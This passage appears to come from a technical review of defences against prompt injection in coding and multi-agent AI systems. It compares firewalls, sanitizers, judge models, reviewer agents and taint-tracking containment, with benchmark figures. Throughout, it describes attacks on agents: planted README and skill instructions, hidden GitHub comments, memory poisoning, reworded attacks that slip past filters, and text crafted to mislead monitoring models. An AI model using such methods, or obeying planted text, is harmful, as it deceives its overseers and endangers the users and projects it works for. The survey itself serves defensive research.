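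| Arrangement | First set: attacks succeeding | First set: harmless cases preserved | New cases: attacks succeeding | New cases: harmless cases preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No firewall | 89.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed rules | 15.8% | 100% | 54.8% | 100% |
| Language model | 53.1% | 95.8% | 50.6% | 92.1% |
| Hybrid | 0% | 100% | 54.8% | 100% |

The hybrid stopped every attack in the first set but fewer than half of the new ones. The gate never called the language model in the hybrid's 744 runs on the new cases, so the hybrid gave the same protection as the rules alone. The gate and the rules both match known patterns, and an attack worded in a new way can get past both. Testing on the first set would not have revealed this problem to a developer.

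The language model did slightly better than the rules on the new attacks, but the 95% interval for its rate runs from 39% to 63%, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Its false positive rate was 7.9%, compared with zero for the rules. The guards that stopped more attacks also damaged more harmless text. With Llama 3.3 70B as the guard, 38.1% of attacks succeeded and 11.7% of harmless cases lost needed content. With GPT-OSS 120B, 59.5% of attacks succeeded and no harmless cases lost needed content.

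In 33 of its 744 runs on the new cases, the language model failed to return a valid answer, and the firewall passed the original text through. The published counts imply that all 33 failures happened on attacks and that those attacks all succeeded. If failures were equally likely on harmless cases, about 11 of the 33 should have occurred there, so something in the attacks probably caused the failures. Blocking the text after a failure, as the OpenClaw stack does, would have lowered attack success from 50.6% to about 44%.

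Quincozes and colleagues did not test a hybrid that always runs both filters. If the rules and the language model missed attacks independently, about 28% of the new attacks would get past it. They also give no delay figures for any arrangement. A gate saves time whenever it skips the language model, but here it skipped the model for every attack that needed the extra check.

These rates are not directly comparable with the Sanitizer's near-zero rates on AgentDojo. Quincozes and colleagues tested the boundary between agent and tool, not a complete agent, so an injection could count as successful even if a careful model might have ignored it. Many of their attacks also broke rules about paths or addresses, which a Sanitizer isn't designed to enforce. They used no adaptive attacks, but the hybrid still lost its perfect score when tested on attacks that the firewalls had not seen.

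A later rule-based design, *SPILLWAY* (2026), cleans tool output without a language model and separately limits the effects of the agent's actions. One of its rules removes text in the format its benchmark uses for injections. That rule will do well on the benchmark, but attackers have no reason to use the same format.

### When a repository is full of instructions

Neither firewall study used a code repository. Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran tests on office work, banking, travel and customer service, and Quincozes and colleagues ran tests on file reading, web addresses and tables. Commands addressed to the reader are unusual in most of that material. The bill is an exception because it contains an instruction to send money to an account, and the Sanitizer wrongly treated it as an attack.

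Repositories normally contain instructions. A README lists the packages to install and the script to run before the tests. A comment may warn against changing the order of two lines, and a contributor guide may require a particular check before each commit. The sub-agent has to follow these instructions to do its work. As Jarmak points out, retrieved material is of little use unless it influences the agent, and attackers exploit that influence.

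Some published filters would remove too much. The cleaning prompt in *CausalArmor* (2026) tells the model to delete instructions and commands and keep only facts relevant to the request. A model that followed this literally would delete the command that runs the tests. *VIGIL* (2026) goes further and removes numbered steps and words such as "must" and "should". It applies these rules to tool descriptions, where they make more sense, but they would leave little of a build guide.

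The Sanitizer's test of whether an instruction relates to the task is better suited to code, but it may still delete a genuine instruction whose purpose isn't obvious, such as a comment in the date parser asking developers to update a second file. It may also keep a malicious instruction that resembles normal set-up work. If an attacker adds a harmful package to the README's list of packages to install before testing, nothing in the text distinguishes it from the others.

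Knowing who wrote each line would help, because the same words can be harmless from a project's owner and an attack from an outsider, as Nakibly and Babo (2026) note in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* They searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for instructions to AI agents in text that GitHub hides from human readers, and confirmed 2,281 cases. Of these, 43 (fewer than 2%) were attacks. In two-thirds of the cases, projects were coordinating their own agents. Other instructions kept agents out of certain areas or told a reviewing agent what tone to use.

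A filter that treated every hidden instruction to an agent as an attack and removed it would therefore be wrong at least 98% of the time. Hidden attacks were also rare, at about one in 3.3 million items, so false alarms would far outnumber them even at a very low false positive rate. This count excludes injections in visible text, like the paragraph in the date-parser example, so attacks overall are more common. In one month of GitHub text, a keyword search for 3,721 typical injection phrases left 123 candidates after some initial filtering, and 116 of them were false positives, including security reports that quoted attacks.

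The person who opens an issue may not have written all of its text. Issues often include text from the project's own template, along with any hidden instructions in it. Without checking for templates, Nakibly and Babo would have blamed the wrong person for 60% of the cases their classifier had confirmed.

Stripping out HTML comments, which GitHub never displays, stopped the hidden attacks in testing. When the researchers replayed the 43 attacks against five models, a small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None succeeded once the researchers had removed the comments. This step doesn't require judging what the text means, but it would also delete the markers that projects use to coordinate their agents, and it would leave the visible paragraph in the date-parser example in place.

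Some repository files exist to instruct agents. *GitInject* (2026) argues that projects need a way to give agents their real conventions, and that it would not work if agents could freely ignore it. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted malicious instructions in such files, while older models from the same companies obeyed them. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed both attacks it received. A better model may therefore help where it is hard to filter out malicious instructions without removing legitimate ones.

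### Filters tested on coding agents

*Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues, June 2026) tested a filter on skills, which are files that tell a coding agent how to do a particular kind of task. Skills consist almost entirely of instructions, and developers can download them from public marketplaces. A second model, the guardian, rewrote the skills either in advance or whenever the agent asked for one.

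| Agent | Attack success: no guardian | Rewritten on request | Rewritten in advance | Tasks completed: no guardian | Rewritten on request | Rewritten in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 36.0% | 12.9% | 7.2% | 80.0% | 82.8% | 87.0% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52.5% | 2.9% | 5.0% | 88.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% |
| OpenCode with Nemotron 3 Super | 12.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 72.0% | 66.0% | 67.0% |

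Without knowing the user's task, the guardian removed most of the attacks and left enough of the instructions for the agents to do most of their tasks. But rewriting in advance deleted all 150 supporting documents and merged their contents into the main files, and the skill for making presentations lost about half its text. An agent could pass the benchmark's tasks and then fail on a different task that needed the missing text.

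The guardian did worse when the researchers reworded the attacks but kept their goals the same. They tested 43 combinations of task and attack, chosen because the new wordings worked well on them. With the original wordings, 9.3% of attacks succeeded, whether the guardian rewrote tool output on request or in advance. When an attack counted as successful if any of its wordings worked, the rate rose to 18.6% with rewriting on request and 39.5% with rewriting in advance. The researchers had searched for wordings that beat an unprotected agent, so an attacker who optimised against the guardian could probably do better.

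Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeSentinel*, take a different approach, built for source code. Their filter parses the code and examines the parts where an attacker can place text for a model without changing what the program does much, such as comments, strings, names and unused blocks. It then applies three checks in turn:

1. Fixed rules look for known injection phrases and odd formatting.
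2. A small language model looks for text that is statistically unusual for that kind of code.
3. The filter neutralises a suspicious part and measures how much the small model's answer changes.

If a part fails any check, the filter removes or replaces it in the copy that the agent reads and leaves the repository unchanged. Attack success fell from 27.1% to 7.7% with Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 18.3% to 5.8% with GPT-5.1-Codex-mini and from 24.1% to 8.3% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All three are small or older models.

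Cleaning also damaged harmless code. Programs still compiled, but the share of solutions passing their tests on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, fell by 6.2 percentage points. On RepoBench, which tests code completion with context from a whole repository, the exact-match score fell from 100% to 67.3% because cleaning changes names and other text. For example, if a sub-agent is fixing a date parser and the filter has renamed a function in its copy, a fix that calls the function by its new name won't work in the real project.

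The filter also weakened against attackers who knew its design. Its detection score fell from 0.82 to between 0.62 and 0.74, depending on their strategy. Cheng and colleagues add that it checks one piece of context at a time and doesn't fully handle long tasks or attacks spread across many files, both of which a sub-agent faces when it follows a bug through a repository.

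## A semantic firewall across the whole agent: TokenWall

A filter on tool output can catch a planted instruction only before the agent reads it. If the filter misses it, traces of the attack may still appear in the agent's reasoning, saved notes or code, so some designs also check text inside the agent. In spring 2025, *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) described an open-source system of this kind that Meta was already using in production. TokenWall, published in July 2026, extends the idea to memory and to messages between an agent's components.

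### LlamaFirewall's three scanners

LlamaFirewall's first scanner, PromptGuard 2, is a small classifier that checks user prompts and tool outputs for wording typical of attacks, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Its predecessor also tried to detect subtler attempts to redirect the agent, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no access to the user's goal.

The second scanner, AlignmentCheck, does take the user's goal into account. A larger language model receives the user's request, the agent's recent steps, and its latest action with the reasoning behind it, and judges whether the action serves a different goal. Chennabasappa and colleagues call this scanner experimental.

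CodeShield, the third, searches generated code for known insecure patterns, such as a database query built by pasting in user input. In a test with 50 code samples per programming language, it found 79% of the insecure code, and 96% of its warnings were correct.

In the date-parser example, a politely worded paragraph in the README could easily get past PromptGuard. AlignmentCheck might catch the edit to the release settings, but its instructions are to accept any action related to the user's request, and the developer asked for a release. CodeShield would probably find nothing, because a changed setting isn't an insecure coding pattern.

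Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the first two scanners on AgentDojo:

| Protection | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

With both scanners on, the agents completed about a tenth fewer tasks than without them. PromptGuard alone stopped 57% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only 39% of those that AlignmentCheck missed. AlignmentCheck added more to the combined defence, stopping 77% of the attacks that PromptGuard missed.

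These 2025 results come from replaying stored recordings of ten models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, facing a single style of attack. An alarm anywhere in a recording counted as a successful defence, even if it came after the harmful action.

PromptGuard did less well on a later benchmark, *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which includes GitHub tasks and puts at least one genuine, useful instruction in the material for every task. The paper lists PromptGuard 2 among the defences that give too little protection. Two stricter filters, ProtectAI and PIGuard, blocked so many useful instructions that agents completed almost nothing. Even these filters did worse when *AutoDojo* (2026) replaced the benchmark's fixed attack with generated ones. Against ProtectAI, attack success rose from 8.2% to 19.1% with GPT-4o-mini.

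### Why TokenWall checks transfers of text

*Token-Flow Firewall* presents TokenWall, a defence for agents like OpenClaw, which keep memories, identity files and installed skills between sessions. An instruction that gets into the agent's memory can cause harm days later, when the page it came from is no longer in view.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, found that attempts to plant false memories in OpenClaw succeeded 87.5% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Telling the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files cut successful planting from 87% to 5%, but it also cut legitimate updates by 93%. A defence that keeps memory useful therefore has to examine the content of each update.

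TokenWall does this by checking text just before it moves from its source to a sink, which is where it will take effect, such as the agent's context, its memory or a tool. A retrieved file can redirect the agent, a memory update can make the redirection last, a message can pass it to another component, and a tool argument can turn it into an action. The check comes before each of these effects, so TokenWall can still remove part of the text or stop the transfer.

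For each transfer, TokenWall prepares an audit record containing:

- the text, with any secrets, file paths, recipients, instructions and tool arguments marked
- its source, and how far the system trusts that source
- its sink, and whether the text will persist there or leave the machine
- the boundary it would cross, and the permissions that apply
- a short summary of what the owner wants

The summary draws only on the owner's requests and other trusted signals, so text in a README can't add to it, even if that text describes what the owner supposedly wants.

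### From README to shell command

Suppose the sub-agent reads the planted paragraph and reports the new release settings to its parent as a project requirement. The parent then runs a shell command to change them. *Token-Flow Firewall* gives no coding example, but its design implies checks at these points:

| Transfer | What might give the attack away | What might hide it |
|---|---|---|
| README to sub-agent's context | An outside file orders a change unrelated to the failing test | READMEs are full of genuine instructions |
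| Sub-agent's report to parent's context | A report on a date bug recommends new release settings | It now looks like the result of an investigation |
| Parent's note to memory, if it saves one | The note would affect later tasks | It resembles an ordinary fact about the project |
| Parent's command to the shell | The command changes how the project publishes releases | The developer asked for a release |

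The first check is probably the most valuable because a sub-agent hasn't yet repeated the attacker's instruction in its report, which would make it more credible. By the last check, the attack matches the developer's request.

The second check depends on which source the record lists. If it lists only the sub-agent, the auditor can't tell that the claim came from a file anyone could edit. *SafeFlow* (2026) addresses this by marking untrusted material and carrying the marks through delegated tasks, messages and tool calls, because a defence can detect some attacks only by examining these steps together.

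The last check, like any check on a command's text, can miss a harmful change inside a script. *AgentBouncer* (November 2026) instead checks the requests that a running program makes to the operating system. Fixed rules settle the common requests, and a language model decides the rest. *AgentBouncer* reuses the model's decision when the same request recurs in a run, which saves time but repeats any mistake.

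### Rules, a small model and a larger one

TokenWall first applies 13 fixed rules. Two can block a transfer outright, one for destructive or irreversible actions without authorisation and the other for connections to private network addresses. The remaining rules attach warnings to the record.

A small language model on the user's own machine, the auditor, then decides whether to allow the transfer, rewrite the text, ask the owner or block the transfer. It also scores the risk and its own uncertainty from 0 to 1, and can allow a transfer without further review only if the risk is at most 0.20 and the uncertainty at most 0.25. Doubtful or high-impact cases go to a larger model, the arbiter, whose decision is final. If the auditor times out or gives an invalid answer, TokenWall blocks the transfer, unlike the language model firewall that Quincozes and colleagues tested.

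### Results on 88 attacks

The test used CIK-Bench, the 88 attack cases that Wang and colleagues wrote for OpenClaw. The cases involve a personal assistant leaking credentials, issuing refunds or deleting its workspace, and in 76 of them the attacker has already tampered with the agent's memory, identity files or skills. The agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the auditor on Qwen3-4B and the arbiter on Qwen3.6-Plus. GPT-5.5 judged whether each attack could still do harm after TokenWall's decision. The table compares TokenWall with two of the seven other defences in the test.

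| Defence | Attacks succeeding | Stopped automatically | Sent to a person | Time per attack case | Harmless cases allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGuardrails | 45.5% | 54.5% | 0% | 0.67 s | 100% |
| ClawKeeper | 14.7% | 15.9% | 69.3% | 64.3 s | 92.1% |
| TokenWall | 12.5% | 54.5% | 33.0% | 16.9 s | 97.4% |

Eleven attacks succeeded against TokenWall and 13 against ClawKeeper, so TokenWall's lead is only two cases. Both totals count every attack sent to a person for approval as stopped. If the owner approved all 29 attacks that TokenWall sent for approval, 45.5% of attacks would succeed, the same rate as with OpenGuardrails, which never asks for approval.

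Anthropic's paid testers approved about 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. At that approval rate, roughly 41% of the attacks would succeed with TokenWall and 75% with ClawKeeper. These figures are only illustrative, because the requests would look different from those the testers saw, but they suggest that TokenWall's main advantage over ClawKeeper is that it relies less on attentive people.

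*Token-Flow Firewall* doesn't report a result for the agent with no defence, but the rates that Wang and colleagues measured for Gemini 3.1 Pro imply about 71% over the same 88 cases. Wang and colleagues counted harmful actions that the agent carried out, whereas in the TokenWall test GPT-5.5 judged whether a transfer could still lead to one. The drop from 71% to 12.5% is therefore only a rough estimate of TokenWall's effect.

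TokenWall allowed 37 of the 38 harmless cases without asking the owner. With one error in 38, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 14%. The auditor is also instructed to prefer allowing ordinary updates that the owner has authorised, the kind of case this test emphasises. A README that mixes real build steps with a planted one would be much harder to judge.

The fixed rules also match the benchmark closely. They mention refunds, cancellations, access grants and passport numbers, which all appear in the CIK-Bench scenarios. The researchers set the score thresholds before the evaluation but did not test TokenWall on a new set of attacks. The hybrid firewall of Quincozes and colleagues lost its perfect score on that kind of test. No outside team appears to have reproduced the results or tested TokenWall on a coding agent.

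### Delay and cost

TokenWall added 0.69 seconds to the average harmless case. In attack cases the auditor took about one second, but 15.9% of them also went to the arbiter, which the published averages imply added about 100 seconds to each. A sub-agent making a hundred transfers at 0.69 seconds each would wait more than a minute in total, and a single escalation would more than double that delay.

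*Token-Flow Firewall* does not report monetary costs. Running the auditor locally avoids fees for most checks and keeps private text on the user's machine, but escalated cases lose both benefits if the arbiter runs elsewhere.

### The first stage sets the ceiling

Suppose the first stage of a filter flags 90% of attacks, and the second stage receives only those and stops 95% of them. The share stopped is

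0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%.

Of all attacks, 14.5% get through, including 10% that get through without reaching the second stage. Even a perfect second stage would therefore raise the share stopped only to 90%.

If both stages examined every text and either could block it, only 0.5% of attacks would get through, assuming independent errors, but false alarms would rise. For example, if the first stage wrongly flags 10% of harmless texts and the second wrongly blocks 5% of those it receives, the two-stage filter blocks 0.5% of harmless texts, while letting either stage block would stop 14.5%.

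Claude Code's auto mode has the same limit. In Anthropic's test on overeager actions, a better second stage could have raised the catch rate from 83% to at most 93.4%.

TokenWall's auditor can also stop attacks itself, so the formula becomes

share stopped = b + e × s,

where b is the share of attacks stopped before the arbiter, e is the share escalated to it, and s is the share of escalated attacks that it stops. The ceiling is b + e. An attack exceeds it only if the auditor wrongly allows the transfer and nothing triggers an escalation. The auditor therefore doesn't have to be right every time, provided it is uncertain when it is wrong.

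There is some evidence that it is. *Token-Flow Firewall* grouped the 73 attacks that reached the auditor by the auditor's highest uncertainty score for each, then calculated how many would have succeeded if the auditor alone had decided. None of the ten attacks scoring below 0.2 would have succeeded, compared with 76% of the 21 scoring between 0.2 and 0.4 and 68% of the 41 scoring between 0.4 and 0.6. But with only ten cases in the lowest group, the true success rate there could be as high as 31%.

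### Removing one component at a time

Without the arbiter, attack success rose from 12.5% to 20.4%. This is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty analysis, in which the auditor's decisions alone would have let 45 of 73 attacks succeed. *Token-Flow Firewall* does not explain the difference. Without the auditor, 94.3% of cases went to the arbiter and the average time rose to 74.7 seconds, but security did not improve. When the auditor gave only a decision, without scores or reasons, attack success reached 28.4% because TokenWall could no longer identify which decisions needed a second check.

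The auditor's size also affected the results. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 23.1% of attacks succeeded. *Token-Flow Firewall* recommends the 4-billion version as the best compromise, but a 14-billion version did better on both main measures, with 9.7% attack success and 16.2 seconds per case. Its own checks were slower, but it was faster overall because it called the arbiter less often. The 4-billion version still makes sense on a computer that can't run the 14-billion one.

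Rewriting was less reliable than blocking. The auditor's rewrites kept all the harmless content but left a third of the attacks able to do harm. With the arbiter's rewrites, that share was only 11%, but they kept the harmless content in just 75% of cases.

### When the text misleads the judge

AlignmentCheck, the auditor and the arbiter are all language models, so text written to mislead the agent might mislead them too. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, reports that three methods of detecting attacks on language-model judges missed 40% to 100% of the attacks in tests. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against small open models, and that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were more resistant but still vulnerable. Those judges were grading answers, and the models are old, so the rates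 don't transfer directly to a current firewall.

Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer two defences. AlignmentCheck receives the agent's reasoning and actions but no tool outputs, so it never reads the README itself. PromptGuard also scans AlignmentCheck's input for known attacks. Both measures help, but the agent's reasoning may repeat the planted text, and PromptGuard is weakest against unfamiliar wording. Auto mode withholds both tool outputs and the agent's explanations from its classifier.

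TokenWall can't withhold suspect text from the auditor, because the auditor has to judge it. *Token-Flow Firewall* relies instead on the structure around the text: the record labels the text's source, outside material can't change the summary of the owner's wishes, and invalid answers lead to a block. The fixed rules run before any model reads the text, and their warnings can help send a case to the arbiter even when the auditor finds no problem.

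That last safeguard matters most. If planted text could make the auditor report low risk and low uncertainty, it might also keep the case from reaching the arbiter, which would lower the ceiling. When a case reaches the arbiter, the arbiter reads the same text along with the auditor's report. Both models are from the Qwen family, so they may share weaknesses, as the two Claude judges in Yang's study may.

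No experiment has tested any of this. *Token-Flow Firewall* assumes an attacker who knows the system's public design but can't bypass the firewall, and its evaluation included no attacks on the auditor.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), from November, presents a method in which the developer sets the largest acceptable share of missed attacks. The method then searches for instructions to the judge that meet this limit with a chosen statistical confidence while blocking as little harmless text as possible. The selected instructions stayed within the limit on held-out tests. But the guarantee covers only attacks that resemble the sample, so it doesn't cover an attacker who keeps rewording the README until the judge accepts it.

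## Defences inside a team of coding agents

In a team of coding agents, one agent can check another's work. Many teams already include a reviewer, which reads the code, and a tester, which runs it. Developers add them to catch bugs, but they may also catch an attack that has got past the filters and reached the coder.

### Adding a tester and a reviewer

*Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development* (Bowers, Khapre and Kalita, 2025) compared a coder alone, a coder with a tester, and a coder with both a reviewer and a tester. Each worked on the 164 short Python problems in HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark. The simulated attacker could already alter the coder's output, and inserted a function meant to send a password file to an outside server. The attacker did this either once or every time the coder produced a new version. An attack succeeded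 if the function remained in the finished code.

| Team | Injection | Code Llama 7B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4.1-mini | Model calls with GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | Once or every time | 100% | 100% | 100% | 164 |
| Coder and tester | Once | 24.4% | 27.4% | 92.5% | 350 |
| Coder and tester | Every time | 100% | 100% | 100% | 350 |
| Coder, reviewer and tester | Once | 19.7% | 21.5% | 1.4% | 847 |
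| Coder, reviewer and tester | Every time | 95.7% | 95.1% | 6.7% | 1,153 |

The tester provides almost no defence, because the inserted function doesn't change the program's answers. The low attack success rates for the two small models after a single injection probably reflect the models' poor coding. When a program failed its tests, the coder wrote a new version without the function. Code Llama solved 24% of the problems in those runs and 24% of the attacks succeeded, while GPT-4.1-mini solved 96% and 92% of the attacks succeeded.

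With GPT-4.1-mini, the reviewer stopped about 93% of the repeated injections that got past the tester, even though its instructions were to check correctness and did not mention security. With the two small models, it stopped about 5%.

With no attack, the three-agent team made 529 model calls, more than three times as many as the coder alone, although both solved about 95% of the problems. An attack raised the number further because rejected code went back to the coder. When the attacker altered every version of the code, the reviewer could only keep rejecting it, which is safe but leaves the developer without clean code.

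### A reviewer that looks only for security problems

Bowers and colleagues then added a security-analysis agent to the end of the coder-and-tester team. It added one call per problem, about 510 in total, and accuracy stayed the same. With GPT-4.1-mini, it stopped every attack that used the plain function or a disguised version of it, and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless programs.

The security agent did much worse when the attacker also added text meant to mislead it. Three variants of the attack, which used false comments, succeeded between 2% and 43% of the time. A fourth, which gave the agent misleading examples, succeeded 72% of the time with GPT-4.1-mini and 87% with Mistral. With Code Llama it succeeded only 48% of the time, but that model also rejected 27% of harmless programs. Like TokenWall's auditor, the security agent had to read text that the attacker controlled.

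The experiment did not combine the reviewer with the security agent, so it does not show what share of the attacks missed by one the other would catch. The attack was also unusually easy to notice, because it put a function that uploads a password file in a short program about sorting a list. A changed release setting in a real project would not stand out like that. Bowers and colleagues add that a function is easier to hide among thousands of lines of code. All three models are old, and two were already small and dated when the study appeared.

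### When the reviewer repeats the coder's mistake

If the README contains a false claim about release settings and the coder relies on it, a reviewer that reads the same README may approve the change because it matches the documentation. Its approval then gives the developer no new information.

Using the same model to write and review code adds to the problem, because a model that writes a vulnerability without recognising it may also approve it. The two Claude judges in Yang's study showed how much such misses can overlap. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human reviewers, but it acknowledges this risk and recommends several reviewers, potentially on different models.

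Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this with 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6. One new session of the same model found 56 of them. A second session found 8 more, while a GPT-5.4 review found 29 more. But GPT-5.4 found 64 errors on its own, more than any of the Claude sessions, so part of its advantage may come from being a better reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as one review by each model.

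Even different models tended to miss the same errors. The Claude and GPT-5.4 reviews missed 65 of the same errors, compared with about 54 expected if the reviews had been independent. Song's results are preliminary because software matched the findings to the planted errors and nobody checked the matches by hand. The study also tested only ordinary mistakes, not text written to influence the reviewer.

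Newer models still often misjudge whether code is correct. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 to judge finished code without telling them who had written it, and the models were right 53% of the time. The same study gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the agent's earlier work. Telling the agents that a hidden test had failed and allowing one repair attempt raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. This supports checking the team's work with tests that its own models did not write.

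A reviewing agent's instructions also affect how many vulnerable changes it approves. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) built vulnerabilities from series of tasks that each looked harmless, then showed the combined changes to reviewing agents. Ten reviewer configurations approved an average of 24.8% of the vulnerable changes. Five reviewers were also tested with instructions to think like an attacker, and they approved between 3.0% and 17.6%. One of these, a small open model, approved 11.6% and raised false alarms on 4.6% of 608 real pull requests. The tests used models from earlier in 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the attacks were not adapted to the new instructions.

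### Which agents to protect

A team with limited resources may want to protect only some of its agents. In *Shadows in the Code*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested three frameworks in which agents design, write and test a complete program. ChatDev and MetaGPT work through these phases in order, while AgentVerse recruits agents as needed and has them discuss the work in rounds.

The study covers two threats. In one, a malicious user asks honest agents for a program with hidden harmful behaviour. In the other, the user is honest but some agents are compromised. The researchers combined 40 ordinary requests with 12 kinds of harmful behaviour, including spyware and ransomware, to make 480 test cases.

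The defence adds instructions not to write harmful code or access sensitive data without permission. These instructions go to the agents when the user is malicious, and into the user's request when the agents are compromised. The table's rates with the defence are approximate because they were calculated by subtracting the published reductions, which appear to be in percentage points, from the original rates.

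| Framework | Malicious user: no defence | Malicious user: defence | Compromised agents: no defence | Compromised agents: defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 93% | 20% | 71% | 26% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 5% | 84% | 77% |
| AgentVerse | 71% | 22% | 45% | 3% |

To find the best placement against a malicious user, the researchers gave the instructions to the agents in one phase, in each pair of phases, and in all three, making seven placements:

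- **MetaGPT** gained most from protecting its design agents.
- **ChatDev** gained most from protecting coding and testing together. Testing was the best single phase.
- **AgentVerse** did best with all three phases protected, although coding and testing together did about as well. Coding was the best single phase.

MetaGPT's result is probably due to the fact that only its first agent receives the request, so a design agent that refuses the harmful part keeps it from the others. ChatDev and AgentVerse send the request to every agent, so a later agent can still act on it.

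Protecting one or two well-chosen phases worked about as well as protecting all three. This fits the pattern of defences that overlap in what they miss, since every agent received the same kind of instruction and ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini.

Compromised agents were also most dangerous in the later phases. Testing was the worst single phase to have compromised in ChatDev, and coding was the worst in the other two systems. Compromising only ChatDev's design agents achieved almost nothing. A coding sub-agent that has followed a planted README is more like a compromised agent than a malicious user, and the defence was less reliable against compromised agents. It barely helped MetaGPT, perhaps because the instructions in the user's request had to pass through several agents before reaching the compromised one.

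None of the study's six measures covers the defence's effect on harmless requests. GPT-4o decided whether each program was malicious and agreed with human evaluators about 86% of the time. GPT-4o-mini is also out of date. The researchers tried the malicious-user attack on ChatDev with 12 other models and found the more advanced ones were often easier to exploit, but those models have been superseded too. *ORBIT* (2026), a newer testing framework, can insert a compromised agent into a team and measure how widely an attack spreads.

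### Tracing what a faulty output has reached

Reviewers and protected agents will miss some attacks. By the time someone notices, other agents may have read the faulty output and started work based on it. It is then too late to stop only the agent that produced it, and stopping the whole team throws away good work. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that tries to stop only the affected work.

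Airlock requires every message, shared file and outside action to pass through trusted software on the agent's machine. This software records which agent read what and when, and a central coordinator combines the records into a graph. Permissions narrow as they pass from parent to child, as in Muruaga's design, but the graph also tracks information that passes between agents with different parents.

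When an alert identifies a faulty output, Airlock follows the graph forward from it. It marks an agent's run as tainted if the run read the faulty output or anything another run produced after becoming tainted. Work that an agent finished before its run became tainted stays clean. If an agent doesn't declare which inputs it used, Airlock treats everything the agent received as used.

In the date-parser example, suppose the first sub-agent writes the false release requirement into the team's shared notes. A second reads the notes and updates the documentation, and a third reads them and prepares to publish. A fourth is fixing an unrelated bug and never opens the notes. An alert about the note would lead Airlock to the second and third sub-agents but not the fourth.

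### Choosing what to revoke

Airlock can respond in two ways. The default, full quarantine, pauses every tainted run, withdraws its ability to send anything out, and holds tainted files and pending actions.

The alternative, the optimised cut, protects only the actions that the operator has listed as dangerous, such as publishing a release. Airlock can pause a task, hold a message or revoke a permission, and gives each of these steps a cost based on the healthy work it would interrupt. It then chooses the cheapest set of steps that blocks every path from tainted work to a protected action:

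minimise the total cost of the chosen steps, so that no path remains.

A step counts only if it can take effect in time. If *L* is the expected delay in reaching the machine, the condition is

current time + planning allowance + *L* < earliest time of the harmful action.

In the example, the least disruptive step might be to revoke the third sub-agent's permission to publish and let it continue running tests. Airlock first applies broader temporary holds where needed. It releases them only after the machines have confirmed the revocation and the coordinator has caught up with their records, so that an action already in progress can't bypass the revocation.

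The drawback of the optimised cut is that tainted agents can keep working. In a smart-home test with a late alert, it blocked every harmful lamp command, but the assistant still got about 33 of 45 answers wrong because answers were not a protected action. A coding team would have to decide whether to protect commits and reports to the parent agent, since the false requirement could keep spreading through any that were left unprotected.

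### How much work it saved

Zhan and colleagues compared Airlock with the built-in controls of A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, and LangGraph, a framework for building them. Scripted workers carried out the tasks. A run was clean if no harmful protected action occurred after the alert. The last column gives the median share of healthy work at risk that survived without anyone having to repeat it.

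| Control | Clean runs | Healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: cancel all agents | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph: return to an earlier checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock: full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock: optimised cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

In matched runs, the difference between Airlock's two options, the optimised cut and quarantine, could be due to chance. The optimised cut clearly helped when the fault spread as fast as the test allowed. It saved all the healthy work that was at risk, while quarantine saved 54%.

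The researchers also ran a smart-home system on current language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5. In every run with a corrupted calendar entry, the agent that read the entry treated it as true. With Airlock, no wrong device command or announcement went out after the alert.

The results depend on a correct alert, which most of the tests supplied automatically. Airlock can detect an agent that exceeds its permissions or resource limits, but a planted edit to a file that the sub-agent is allowed to change would trigger neither check. Airlock also can't undo actions from before the alert or erase false information from an agent's memory. It assumes that agents don't try to evade it.

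Scale also limits Airlock. With 63 agents, the coordinator fell up to two minutes behind, and only one of 22 runs was clean. Airlock never falsely reported containing the fault in those runs, but harmful actions went ahead before their records arrived.

### The case study with coding agents

In the test closest to software development, three coding agents revised a document, with Claude Code as the author and OpenAI's Codex and Google's Antigravity as the reviewers. A storage fault gave a reviewer an outdated copy three times. Each time, Airlock decided within 8 milliseconds to hold one pending post to the shared message board, about a minute before the post was due. Recording the agents' activity took up to 9.1% of a reviewer's running time and less than 1% of the author's.

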